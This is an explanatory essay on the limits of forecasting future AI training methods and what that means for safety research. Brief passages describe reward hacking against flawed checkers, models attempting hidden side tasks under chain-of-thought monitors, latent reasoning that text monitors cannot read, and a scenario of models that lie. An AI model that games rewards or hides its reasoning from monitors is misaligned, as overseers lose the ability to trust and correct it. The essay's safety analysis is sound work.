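# Limits on forecasting future AI training methods, and how to prepare safety measures without knowing them

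## Training methods and what it means to forecast them

A training method is the whole procedure that turns data and computation into a working AI system. It consists of an objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the data, the model's architecture, an optimiser (the rule for changing the model's parameters), and the order in which developers run the stages. Forecasting a training method means saying, before a system exists, how its developers will train it. Such forecasts are useful to people who work on AI safety because many safety measures rely on assumptions about how a system was trained, and nobody knows which methods will be used to train the most capable systems of the coming years.

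A paradigm is a general approach to building AI that many training methods share. The dominant one today is the large language model (LLM), a large neural network pretrained on text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Training methods have changed a lot within this paradigm, so it helps to know how developers train models now before asking what they might do next.

### How developers train a current model

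The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. Over many adjustments, the network comes to represent patterns that no programmer wrote down. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the most relevant parts of the input.

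Training starts with pretraining, in which developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over every position t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This sum is higher when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous amounts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

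The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, calls such a model "knowledge without behavior". Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning next, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. It is still trained to predict tokens, but only those in the answer.

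Imitation works poorly where there is no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives politeness, tone and harmlessness as examples. For these, developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual formula, which *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) traces to Bradley and Terry (1952), sets the log-odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B equal to r(A) − r(B), the difference between the rewards the model assigns them. The chance is even when the rewards are equal, and about 73 people in 100 would choose A if its reward were higher by 1. The LLM then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the LLM's weights to favour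 answers that score well.

A reward model only estimates what people like, and an LLM under heavy training can find answers that score well without being good. This problem is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek cited it as the reason it used no neural reward model to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model it described in January 2025. DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks whose answers a program can check. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists just two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in a marked-off block before the answer. Without worked examples to copy, the model began to reflect on its own steps and explore alternative approaches. The text in which a model works through a problem like this is called its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also attributes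 the reasoning of OpenAI's models to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement of this kind makes some of a model's existing attempts more likely and others less likely. *What Broke & Why* points out that it cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. This limit matters for forecasting because it means successful pretraining has to come first.

Beyond that, the sequence varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages, puts RLHF last, to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless. Developers of models for reasoning and multi-step tasks often omit preference training. DeepSeek changed its procedure between V3.2 and V4. For tasks that are hard to check, it dropped the conventional reward model and had the LLM itself grade answers against written criteria. It also replaced one of V3.2's reinforcement learning stages. Instead, it trained separate specialists in mathematics,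 coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had produced.

The objective determines what counts as an improvement, the data determine what the model can learn from, and the architecture determines what the model can compute and how much computation that takes. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and that with a million tokens of context it needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor.

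There is some evidence that changing the optimiser to speed up training can also alter how a model responds to later training. Developers of leading open models have largely moved from an optimiser called AdamW to one called Muon, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) documents, and DeepSeek cites faster and more stable training as its reason. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared how well small models trained with each optimiser learned a new task and how much they forgot in doing so. The Muon models did better when there was little pretraining data, but the AdamW models overtook them when there was more. The models in the main comparison had 60 million parameters, a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's, so the result may not hold for larger models.

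### Three levels of detail

Forecasts of training methods vary widely in detail, and people can't settle whether such forecasts are possible until they say how much detail they mean. Three levels of detail are enough for most purposes. A family forecast names the general approach, a recipe forecast names the main stages and their objectives, and a specification contains everything needed to run the training.

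Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2020, "neural networks with more computation" would have been a correct family forecast of these models, but it would have been equally correct about a text model that answers at once, or an agent that learns by playing games and uses no text.

Families of training methods can be broad or narrow. Scott Alexander, in his essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arranges the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Someone who predicts a "new paradigm" can then say where on this tree it will branch off. On Alexander's reading, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people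 at most intellectual work) to use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Both reject the LLM route, but a safety researcher would prepare differently for each prediction.

At the level of the recipe, the 2020 forecast would have been "a text model trained by reinforcement on checkable problems". A reader could have inferred from this that progress would come early in mathematics and code, where programs can check answers. They could also have inferred that flaws in the checking programs would become a safety problem, because training would reward a model for exploiting them.

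A full specification requires much more detail. For the reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an algorithm called GRPO, a learning rate of 0.000003, a coefficient of 0.001 on the penalty for drifting away from a reference model, 32 questions and 512 answers per step, and 10,400 steps. GRPO has the model answer each question several times (here 16) and favours the answers that score above their group's average. DeepSeek researchers published GRPO in 2024, so a forecaster who wanted to include it in 2020 would have had to invent it. The base model needs its own specification, which includes the number of layers, the mixture of documents and the schedule for lowering the learning rate.

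Most of those settings could have been different. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the groups that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result in the months after its release. They used different base models and training sets of different sizes (40,000 problems in one case, 130,000 in another), and in some cases they replaced GRPO with another algorithm or rewarded correct answers but not format. They were all following one recipe with different specifications, which is good evidence that the recipe can be described separately from its specifications and is a sensible target for a forecast.

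Its lower boundary is unclear, though. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on a small amount of human-designed data, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples that included the model's own best answers, and more reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The one-line recipe from 2020 covers only the second stage. DeepSeek does not seem to have planned the full sequence from the start either. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path from the company's own papers, shows that the four stages emerged in response to problems with R1-Zero, and notes two other approaches that the team tried early on and abandoned.

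Detailed forecasts of how closed models will be trained are also hard to check afterwards. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fully open model, notes that the developers of the leading closed models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, do not disclose architecture, data or methods. Anthropic (2026) has disclosed that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 on large and diverse datasets and then applied "substantial post-training". A detailed forecast of how Anthropic would train that model could be entirely correct, and nobody outside the company could confirm it. Any public record of which forecasts succeeded or failed will therefore mostly cover predictions about families of methods and rough recipes.

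### Methods, capabilities, dates and computation

Much AI forecasting requires no opinion on how training will work. Capability forecasts are predictions of what systems will be able to do, such as pass a given test. Other forecasts are about when a system will first do it, or how much computation developers will use. A forecaster can plot the best score on a benchmark over several years and extend the line without saying what will keep it rising.

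Recent history shows that a forecast can be right about AI capabilities and wrong about the methods that produce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from making models bigger and from using more data and computation in initial training. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. Someone who extrapolated benchmark scores could have predicted them well throughout, but would still have prepared for the wrong kind of system if they had assumed that the next gains would again come from size.

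Alexander turns this into a general argument. He thinks extrapolating from current LLMs is the best way to forecast AI progress, even if LLMs never reach AGI. He expects developers to look for a replacement when the old approach stalls, and progress to then resume from about the same point at about the same rate. This assumes that developers will find some method in time, which may be right, but it doesn't predict which one, so it doesn't help in choosing a safety measure that works on one method and fails on another.

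A correct method forecast can be just as uninformative about dates. Our imaginary forecaster of 2020 knew the recipe for reasoning models but could not tell when it would begin to work. If reinforcement can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes, the recipe might well have failed on the weaker base models of that year because they made too few attempts worth strengthening. Similarly, forecasts of computation put an upper limit on the size of a training run but don't show how developers will divide the total between predicting text and practising on problems.

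### Why the method matters for safety

Reasoning models work through problems in text, so one safety measure is to have a second system read that text for signs that the model intends something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this opportunity new and fragile. In Anthropic's tests, monitors almost always caught Claude Opus 5.5 attempting a hidden side task when they could read its reasoning, and far less often when they could not.

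A monitor that only reads text is useless if the model never writes out its reasoning. Several research groups have built models with latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numerical states. Other kinds of monitor can examine those states, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that whether latent reasoning is harder to monitor depends on the task and the monitor. A capability forecast would not reveal a change from written to latent reasoning, because a system that reasons in text and one that doesn't could earn identical scores.

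The 2020 recipe would have given little warning either. "A text model trained by reinforcement on checkable problems" doesn't tell us whether people will be able to follow the model's reasoning. They often could not follow R1-Zero's, because its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek addressed this in R1 partly by adding a reward for keeping to one language. A whole class of safety measures depends on readable reasoning, which was decided here by a training detail too fine for the recipe to include.

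How far can anyone forecast the methods that will be used to train future systems, and at which of these levels? Given the answer, which safety measures should researchers develop now, how should they divide their effort among the possible methods, and how early should they start?

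## The argument that inventions cannot be predicted

Some philosophers argue that predicting a truly new invention is logically impossible, so better data or cleverer forecasters would not help. If they are right, safety researchers cannot work out in advance how developers will train future systems. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known argument for this view in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

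### Popper's argument

By historicism Popper meant theories that claim to have found laws or patterns in history and to predict from them where society is heading. Marxism was his main example, because Marx expected capitalism to break down and socialism to replace it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, lays out Popper's case in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
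2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about producing food. The example shows how new knowledge can ruin a forecast, but a single example doesn't show that every forecast must fail.

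Premise 1 hardly matters for training methods. Popper needed it to link knowledge to history, but a training method is itself knowledge, so premise 2 alone would settle whether anyone can forecast one. The two premises also support the third line less well than they seem to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article from an institute that promotes Austrian economics, accepts for the sake of argument that Popper is right and points out that we could still know some things about the future. Popper's reasoning would only show that we can't know all the important developments.

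Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. He rejected the unconditional prophecy that one age must give way to another. The forecast "if computation gets cheaper, developers will train larger models" is conditional, so it is the kind he accepted.

Popper's short defence of premise 2 is that if knowledge grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof.

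### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Popper also believed he had a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the same preface, where he says the proof shows that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published the proof itself in *The Open Universe* (1982).

Suppose that at noon someone asks a computer to predict exactly what it will have worked out by one o'clock. The answer depends on every step the computer takes in that hour, including the steps it takes to make the prediction. If it has to trace all of them, and tracing a step takes at least as long as performing it, the computer can't finish the prediction before one o'clock. Popper applied his proof to groups of predictors who share their results, and so to whole societies. He concluded that no society can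 scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

This is a good argument against exact and complete self-prediction. It is much weaker against rough predictions, because they can skip steps. A researcher who starts an experiment on Monday can predict that by Friday she will know whether a new optimiser is faster than the old one. She may also have good reasons to expect that it will be. She can make both predictions without first tracing every step of her own reasoning that week.

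The proof doesn't apply to outsiders, because they are predicting someone else's results. A chemistry teacher can predict what the students will discover in next week's practical because the teacher already knows it. Similarly, an employee of an AI company that has secretly tested a new training method might be able to predict what its competitors will publish a year later. An AI system that did research faster than people could also be an outsider of this kind.

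Popper could reply that the employee belongs to society, so society already has the knowledge and nobody has predicted anything new. That is a fair defence of his claim about societies, but the employee's forecast is just as useful. Safety researchers want to know what developers will do, and it matters little to them whether the method is new to everyone or only to the public.

Prediction is harder for outsiders, who would need to know most of what the researchers know. Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, describes two further difficulties in *After Virtue* (1981). Competitors have an interest in keeping each other badly informed, and an outside observer is likely to pick up the same false impressions. Observers also can't predict their own actions before they have decided what to do, so they can't fully predict people whom those actions will influence. A safety researcher is in this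 position if their results might persuade a company to drop a training method.

This argument can be pushed too far. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, Morrison (1972) replied to an earlier paper by MacIntyre that if he were correct, nobody could scientifically predict anything social, and she rejected his position. In practice, most safety research has limited influence on what companies do, so an outsider's forecast can ignore that influence and still be roughly right.

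### The wheel

MacIntyre also retells an example that he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. To predict an invention, one has to say what it is, and MacIntyre holds that saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

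MacIntyre limits the claim to radically new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane, but anybody who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. MacIntyre calls the result new but not radically new. He also sets aside lucky guesses and old prophecies, because he is interested only in predictions based on good reasons.

These limits are reasonable, but with them the argument rules out much less. Many training methods seem more like Verne's flying machine than like the wheel, because they combine existing ideas. The recipe for reasoning models combines text models, reinforcement learning and programs that can check answers, all of which researchers already had in 2020. GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero, still had to be invented, but it is a form of reinforcement learning, and its inventors could explain it in terms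 that every specialist already understood.

The word "radically" is also a problem. Almost any invention looks like a combination of older ideas once somebody has explained it. For example, one could describe the wheel as a slice of log with a stick through the middle. A defender of the argument can therefore dismiss every successful prediction by saying the invention wasn't radical enough. To avoid this, MacIntyre would need a test for radical novelty that people could apply before the invention arrives, and he doesn't offer one.

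MacIntyre makes a separate argument from mathematics. To predict which unproven statements in number theory mathematicians will prove in the next ten years, he says, a program would need a procedure for identifying provable statements. He says the logician Alonzo Church gave us the strongest reasons to think no such procedure exists, and concludes that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

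This doesn't follow, because Church's result rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, and MacIntyre asks his imaginary program to identify only some of them. A program can do that by searching for proofs and listing the statements it proves. It would then be proving the theorems itself, much as the Stone Age speaker invented the wheel. But a mathematician who can't prove a famous conjecture can still have good reasons to think that someone will probably prove it within ten years.

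### Concepts that nobody has yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offers a better candidate for a test of novelty. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) argues that later science relies on concepts that earlier scientists lacked, so they could not have understood its discoveries even if someone had told them. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics, or Newton quantum physics, without learning the new science from the beginning. People in the ancient world knew swords well but did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had no concept of carbon or electrical conduction.

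We can turn this into a test by asking whether an expert of the time would have understood a plain description of the invention. Reasoning models pass easily, because any AI researcher in 2020 would have understood "a text model trained by reinforcement on checkable problems", whether or not they expected it to work. A scientist in 1930 would have needed several lessons in computing first.

Rescher adds that new concepts bring new questions, so forecasters can't list the questions that future scientists will ask. This is a real problem for safety research. In 2010 nobody had much reason to ask whether a model's chain of thought would stay readable, because no language models worked through problems in text. People preparing safety measures then could have answered all their questions correctly and still missed that one.

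Most of Rescher's examples span centuries, however. Far fewer new concepts appear in five or ten years, and much of what developers use today is old. The transformer still contains the multi-layer perceptron, which Scott Alexander's tree of AI methods dates to 1967. The argument from missing concepts is therefore strong for forecasts fifty years ahead but fairly weak for forecasts three years ahead. McDonough similarly says that economic forecasts can be fairly reliable over the next few years but not over fifty.

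Unexpected discoveries can still come quickly. Rescher tells how Louis Pasteur, while studying chicken cholera, accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill and recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. Pasteur had been working on something else, so a forecast based on his research plans would have missed the discovery.

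Rescher also claims that the most important innovations are the least predictable, because unpredictability is part of what makes them important. That may be true of scientific revolutions, but it is a poor guide to AI safety. A new training method is important to safety researchers if it changes which safety measures work, and a widely expected method can do that as well as a surprising one.

### Television and the definition of future knowledge

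Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. This looks like a counterexample to Popper's argument, since they seem to have known something about a future invention without having invented it.

The best reply is that they predicted what television would do but left open how it would work. That amounts to a capability forecast, which Popper's supporters can accept without conceding that methods can be predicted. On that reading, a real counterexample would need someone who correctly described the main working parts in advance and had good reasons for choosing them. Television does show, however, that "nobody can predict inventions" is too broad.

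A Mises Wire article objects that Popper has made his conclusion true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and don't have now, nobody has any of it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't prevent somebody from correctly predicting a training method today. It only means that the method would no longer count as future knowledge.

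Popper's supporters can answer that history is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated, so there will surely be more. Mises Wire also expects more. But this is a generalisation from experience, so one can ask how often it holds, in which fields and over what period. Popper promised a conclusion that followed from logic alone, but what he can prove that way is either trivial or, in the case of self-prediction, limited to exact and complete predictions. Only the claim from experience would trouble a forecaster of training methods, and it allows exceptions.

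### Describing a method and knowing that it works

The wheel is also a misleading example because, unlike most modern inventions, it takes little more work to invent once someone has described it. People who understand what a wheel is can more or less see that it will roll.

People can describe an invention decades before anyone manages to invent it. Physicists can explain how a fusion power plant would use magnets to hold extremely hot hydrogen in a ring, how the nuclei would fuse, and how the heat would drive a turbine. They have had designs for such reactors since the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a fusion plant that generates more electricity than it uses.

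MacIntyre could reply that these physicists have only given an outline, and that a complete description of a working plant would be the invention. This is his best defence, but it concedes that people can describe the general approach and main parts of an invention long before anyone invents it, which is what a family or recipe forecast requires. Even a complete set of drawings would leave some doubt until somebody built the plant and switched it on. Since an invention requires evidence that it works as well as a description, a forecaster can have the description before anyone has made the invention.

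Training methods are much more like fusion plants than wheels, because people can describe one without knowing whether it will work. DeepSeek's researchers could describe two other approaches they tried on the way to R1, but they abandoned both. Small tests don't always settle the question either. In the comparison of the optimisers Muon and AdamW, the ranking reversed when the models had more pretraining data. Likewise, the forecaster in 2020 could describe the recipe for reasoning models without knowing whether it would work yet.

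People also wrongly dismiss inventions they can already conceive of. As evidence that even experts have a poor record in forecasting science, Rescher quotes the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that there was much usable energy inside the atom. Millikan had the concepts he needed to understand the proposal, but he was wrong about whether it would work, and no argument about the logic of new concepts explains that kind of mistake.

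People can describe a method before there is evidence that it works. This makes forecasting easier because they can list candidate methods without having invented any of them, but it also makes forecasting harder because the list may be long and most candidates may fail. If a forecast has to describe a method in detail, publishing it might help developers find the method sooner, depending on how much of their difficulty is in describing the method and how much is in making it work.

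People sometimes have evidence that an invention is possible before anyone can say how to build it. For example, the human brain learns from experience and can do an enormous range of intellectual work, so some physical process must be able to produce general intelligence. This is a reason to expect that AGI is possible.

Rescher can accept this, because he sees no problem with predicting that a discovery will happen. He denies that we can know in advance what it will consist of, and the brain offers little help with that. Birds showed that flight was possible, but aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The brain lends some support to using neural networks, which loosely resemble it, but neuroscientists don't yet understand its learning procedure well enough for developers to copy it. The brain's existence also doesn't show that people will find a suitable method by any particular date.

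### Specifications, recipes and probabilities

Rescher accepts that forecasts can be reliable if they are vague enough. He compares them to guesses about the height of a tree. Somebody might estimate 25 feet and be quite sure that the true height is within 5 feet of that, almost certain that it is within 10, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards.

The same trade-off holds for forecasts of training methods, and probability theory shows why. Every specification belongs to a recipe, and every recipe belongs to a family, so

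P(specification) ≤ P(recipe) ≤ P(family).

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that developers will use large neural networks. If they do, she gives a particular recipe a 30% chance, and if they use that recipe, she gives one exact specification a one-in-a-thousand chance. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% for the recipe and 0.24 × 0.001 = 0.024% for the specification.

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are most convincing against predicting a training method's full specification. Writing out the specification in advance can mean inventing parts of the method, as with GRPO, and a forecaster would have no good reason to choose one exact combination of settings over another. Ten settings with five plausible values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations.

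Safety researchers seldom need the full specification of a future training method. When a single detail does matter, as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language did, a forecaster can ask about it without predicting the rest. For example, a forecaster can ask whether developers will reward models for readable reasoning without knowing what learning rate they will use.

Whether a forecast is possible depends on which concepts people already have, as well as on how much detail it contains. The arguments also rule out forecasting a family of methods if nobody has the concept of that family yet. Someone in 1930 could not have named neural networks as the approach behind a future AI system, even in a vague forecast. But it can be possible to forecast a fairly detailed recipe if its parts already exist.

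The wording of a forecast can also make it look more informative than it is. MacIntyre imagines a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same move as he does in the same position. If the player learns that his twin faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the move his twin made, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. "Developers will adopt whichever optimiser trains models most cheaply" is a forecast of this kind. It is probably roughly true, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know which optimiser that will be.

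None of these arguments stops a forecaster from spreading probability over several recipes. Popper's premise is about what people know, and one can give a recipe a 30% chance without knowing whether it will work. It is even possible to reason carefully about evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a team plans to test a recipe on a medium-sized model next month and gives the test a 40% chance of success. After a success, the team would be 90% confident that the recipe works at full scale, and after a failure it would be 5% confident. Its confidence today should then be

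0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

The team doesn't know today what it will know next month, as Popper says, but it can still give the recipe a 39% chance and plan on that basis.

MacIntyre could object that a prediction needs rational grounds and that these percentages may be little more than guesses. This worry is serious, but it concerns the quality of the evidence in each case. Small experiments, the known weaknesses of current methods and the plans of the leading companies all provide some evidence. A forecaster can also check afterwards whether the things she called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time.

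Missing concepts do limit how far she can spread her probability. She might put 35% on one recipe, 25% on another and 15% on a third, leaving 25% for recipes nobody has thought of. She can adjust the first three figures as new experiments come in, but the last is much harder to adjust because nobody can say what results to expect from a recipe nobody has described. The most useful evidence for setting that last figure is how often past successful methods had appeared on anyone's list beforehand.

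## How past forecasts of AI methods turned out

Few people track how forecasts about training methods turn out. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2026), part of a yearly series, evaluates twelve forecasts about 2025. Ten concern what AI would do or what effects it would have, and only two concern how developers would build it. The evidence on method forecasts therefore comes from a handful of cases, most of them well known because the forecasts were strikingly right or wrong.

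We can compare these cases by who made the forecast and when, how detailed it was, what probability the forecaster gave, and whether developers adopted the method. If they did, the time between forecast and adoption is how much warning a safety researcher could have had.

In one of Taylor's two cases, Jack Gallagher predicted on 30 October 2024 that a year later people would mostly have stopped using the optimiser Adam, from which AdamW derives, because there were enough promising candidates to replace it. Taylor calls this partially correct, since Muon had become popular and the developers of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, had used it. Gallagher found the result more mixed than he had expected. Developers of leading open models have largely switched since then, so he was right about the direction and a little early. But he didn't say which optimiser would replace Adam, so his forecast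 gave safety researchers no reason to study Muon in particular.

### Reinforcement learning, expected in 2016

In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it a better than 10% chance and used that possibility to argue for safety research on existing methods. If developers built prosaic AGI, he thought they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, because other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

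This was a fairly good forecast of a family of methods. Developers applied reinforcement learning to leading language models through RLHF in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024, six and eight years after the forecast. Christiano also worried that developers knew how to make a system maximise a reward that was easy to calculate, but not how to make it pursue what people wanted. Anyone who took that worry seriously in 2016 had years to think about reward hacking before it became a practical problem in language models.

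Christiano didn't mention pretraining on text. He imagined a system that learns to play games and an automated company that maximises its profit, whereas today's developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. He also didn't suggest that models would reason in plain language, so his forecast would not have led anyone to the idea of monitoring their chains of thought.

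He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given a 10–20% probability to the approaches he was now calling prosaic. He thought they could have given those approaches 20–40% if the question had been what prosaic AGI would look like.

These figures are Christiano's 2016 estimates of what someone could have said in 1990, made when he already knew which approaches had succeeded. They would be encouraging if someone had given them in 1990, but he cited nobody who did. Neural networks were one of several approaches at the time, and someone who has watched them succeed would find it hard to judge how promising they had looked compared with the others. A better test would be to collect what AI researchers wrote in 1990 and count how many made similar predictions.

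### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is far more detailed. Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if those events had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that companies would fine-tune large pretrained models to answer questions and hold conversations in 2022, and that by 2024 they would stop making models much bigger. He expected some systems to write notes to themselves in a "stream of consciousness", but to get distracted and drift into gibberish. By 2025, he predicted, developers would make models run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several models or several copies of one model pass work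 to each other. Developers would train these systems by reinforcement learning, and the breakthrough would come from the board game Diplomacy, whose players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another.

Kokotajlo graded the essay himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had correctly predicted that developers would combine language models with the reinforcement learning that had produced game-playing systems in the 2010s. But he called his forecast "totally wrong" in expecting them to train the models on games, because they built training environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems instead.

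Other accounts of 2025 support the part he got right. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a review that attributes most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size as before. Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that checkable answers let developers train on large amounts of data.

The imaginary forecaster of 2020 predicted "a text model trained by reinforcement on checkable problems". Kokotajlo predicted the text model, the written reasoning and the reinforcement, but not the checkable problems. This omission matters for safety. In his story, the models lie about whether they will betray other players, and nobody minds because they learned to lie by training on Diplomacy. A researcher who prepared for such systems would have concentrated on learned deception, and might have paid little attention to models that pass a coding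 test by exploiting a flaw in it.

He was also too pessimistic about written, or chain-of-thought, reasoning. He described the method about three years ahead but predicted that it would disappoint developers in 2024, the year it actually began to work well.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text well can be made into a chatbot. A chatbot can write at length to work towards a better answer, and then several chatbots can check each other's work. None of these steps needed a concept that people lacked in 2021, so his forecast is more like Verne describing a flying machine than like someone in the Stone Age predicting the wheel. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

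A reader's assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covers all 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, most of which are not about training methods. Its yearly figures add up to 19 wholly correct predictions, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong. The share that were wholly correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. A decline is to be expected when each year's story builds on the last, but three years are too few to measure it properly.

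### Methods in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in the same style. In it, a fictional company adopts two new methods in March 2027. One is latent reasoning, which lets the model pass much more information from one step to the next than it could in words. The other is repeated amplification and distillation. The company runs many copies of a model or lets it work for longer to get better answers (amplification), trains a model to give those answers directly (distillation), and then repeats the process with the improved model.

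Neither forecast is due yet. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the group behind the scenario, estimates that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. If the methods were delayed in proportion, they would arrive about 35 months after April 2025 instead of 23, in early 2028 instead of March 2027. But a new training method may not be late by the same proportion as a benchmark score.

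A reader brought up continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing after deployment. One of the scenario's authors replied that it appears in the scenario in early 2027. The AI Futures Project therefore didn't count its absence in 2025 as a mistake. That is reasonable, and it shows why a forecast about a method needs a date as well as a description.

The forecast about amplification and distillation will be hard to score even when its date comes. DeepSeek had already trained R1 partly on the model's own best answers, months before the scenario appeared. On a loose reading, the forecast had therefore come true before it was made, but a strict reading could require a developer to repeat the cycle many times at great expense. The forecast about latent reasoning will be easier to score, provided developers disclose whether their models use it.

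### A rival to the transformer

The most precise forecast in the record came from testingthewaters (2025), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. At the end of July 2025, the writer argued in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* that safety researchers had focused too much on LLMs and were ignoring another line of research that was close to maturity.

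Developers train nearly all leading models offline, so the models stop learning before people start using them. They also feed the model random samples from a huge collection of text, so it can't use one sample to predict the next. People learn continuously and in sequence. The writer thought that systems that learned more like people would need far less data and computation, and cited the human brain as proof that such efficiency is possible.

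The most promising candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from a small company called Sapient Intelligence. An HRM has two modules that repeatedly update its internal state, a slow one for planning and a fast one for carrying out steps. The original had 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, with no general text. It scored well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The writer estimated that it used thousands of times fewer parameters than an OpenAI model it beat.

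The forecast gave about 75% to four things happening together before 1 February 2026:

1. Somebody would release a new model that didn't adapt a pretrained transformer or distil a larger pretrained model.
2. It would continue this line of research or take inspiration from it.
3. Its language abilities would equal or surpass those of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.
4. It would have at least 10 to 100 times fewer parameters than GPT-4.

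Continual learning appeared in the essay's opening claim, but on this list it only earned bonus points.

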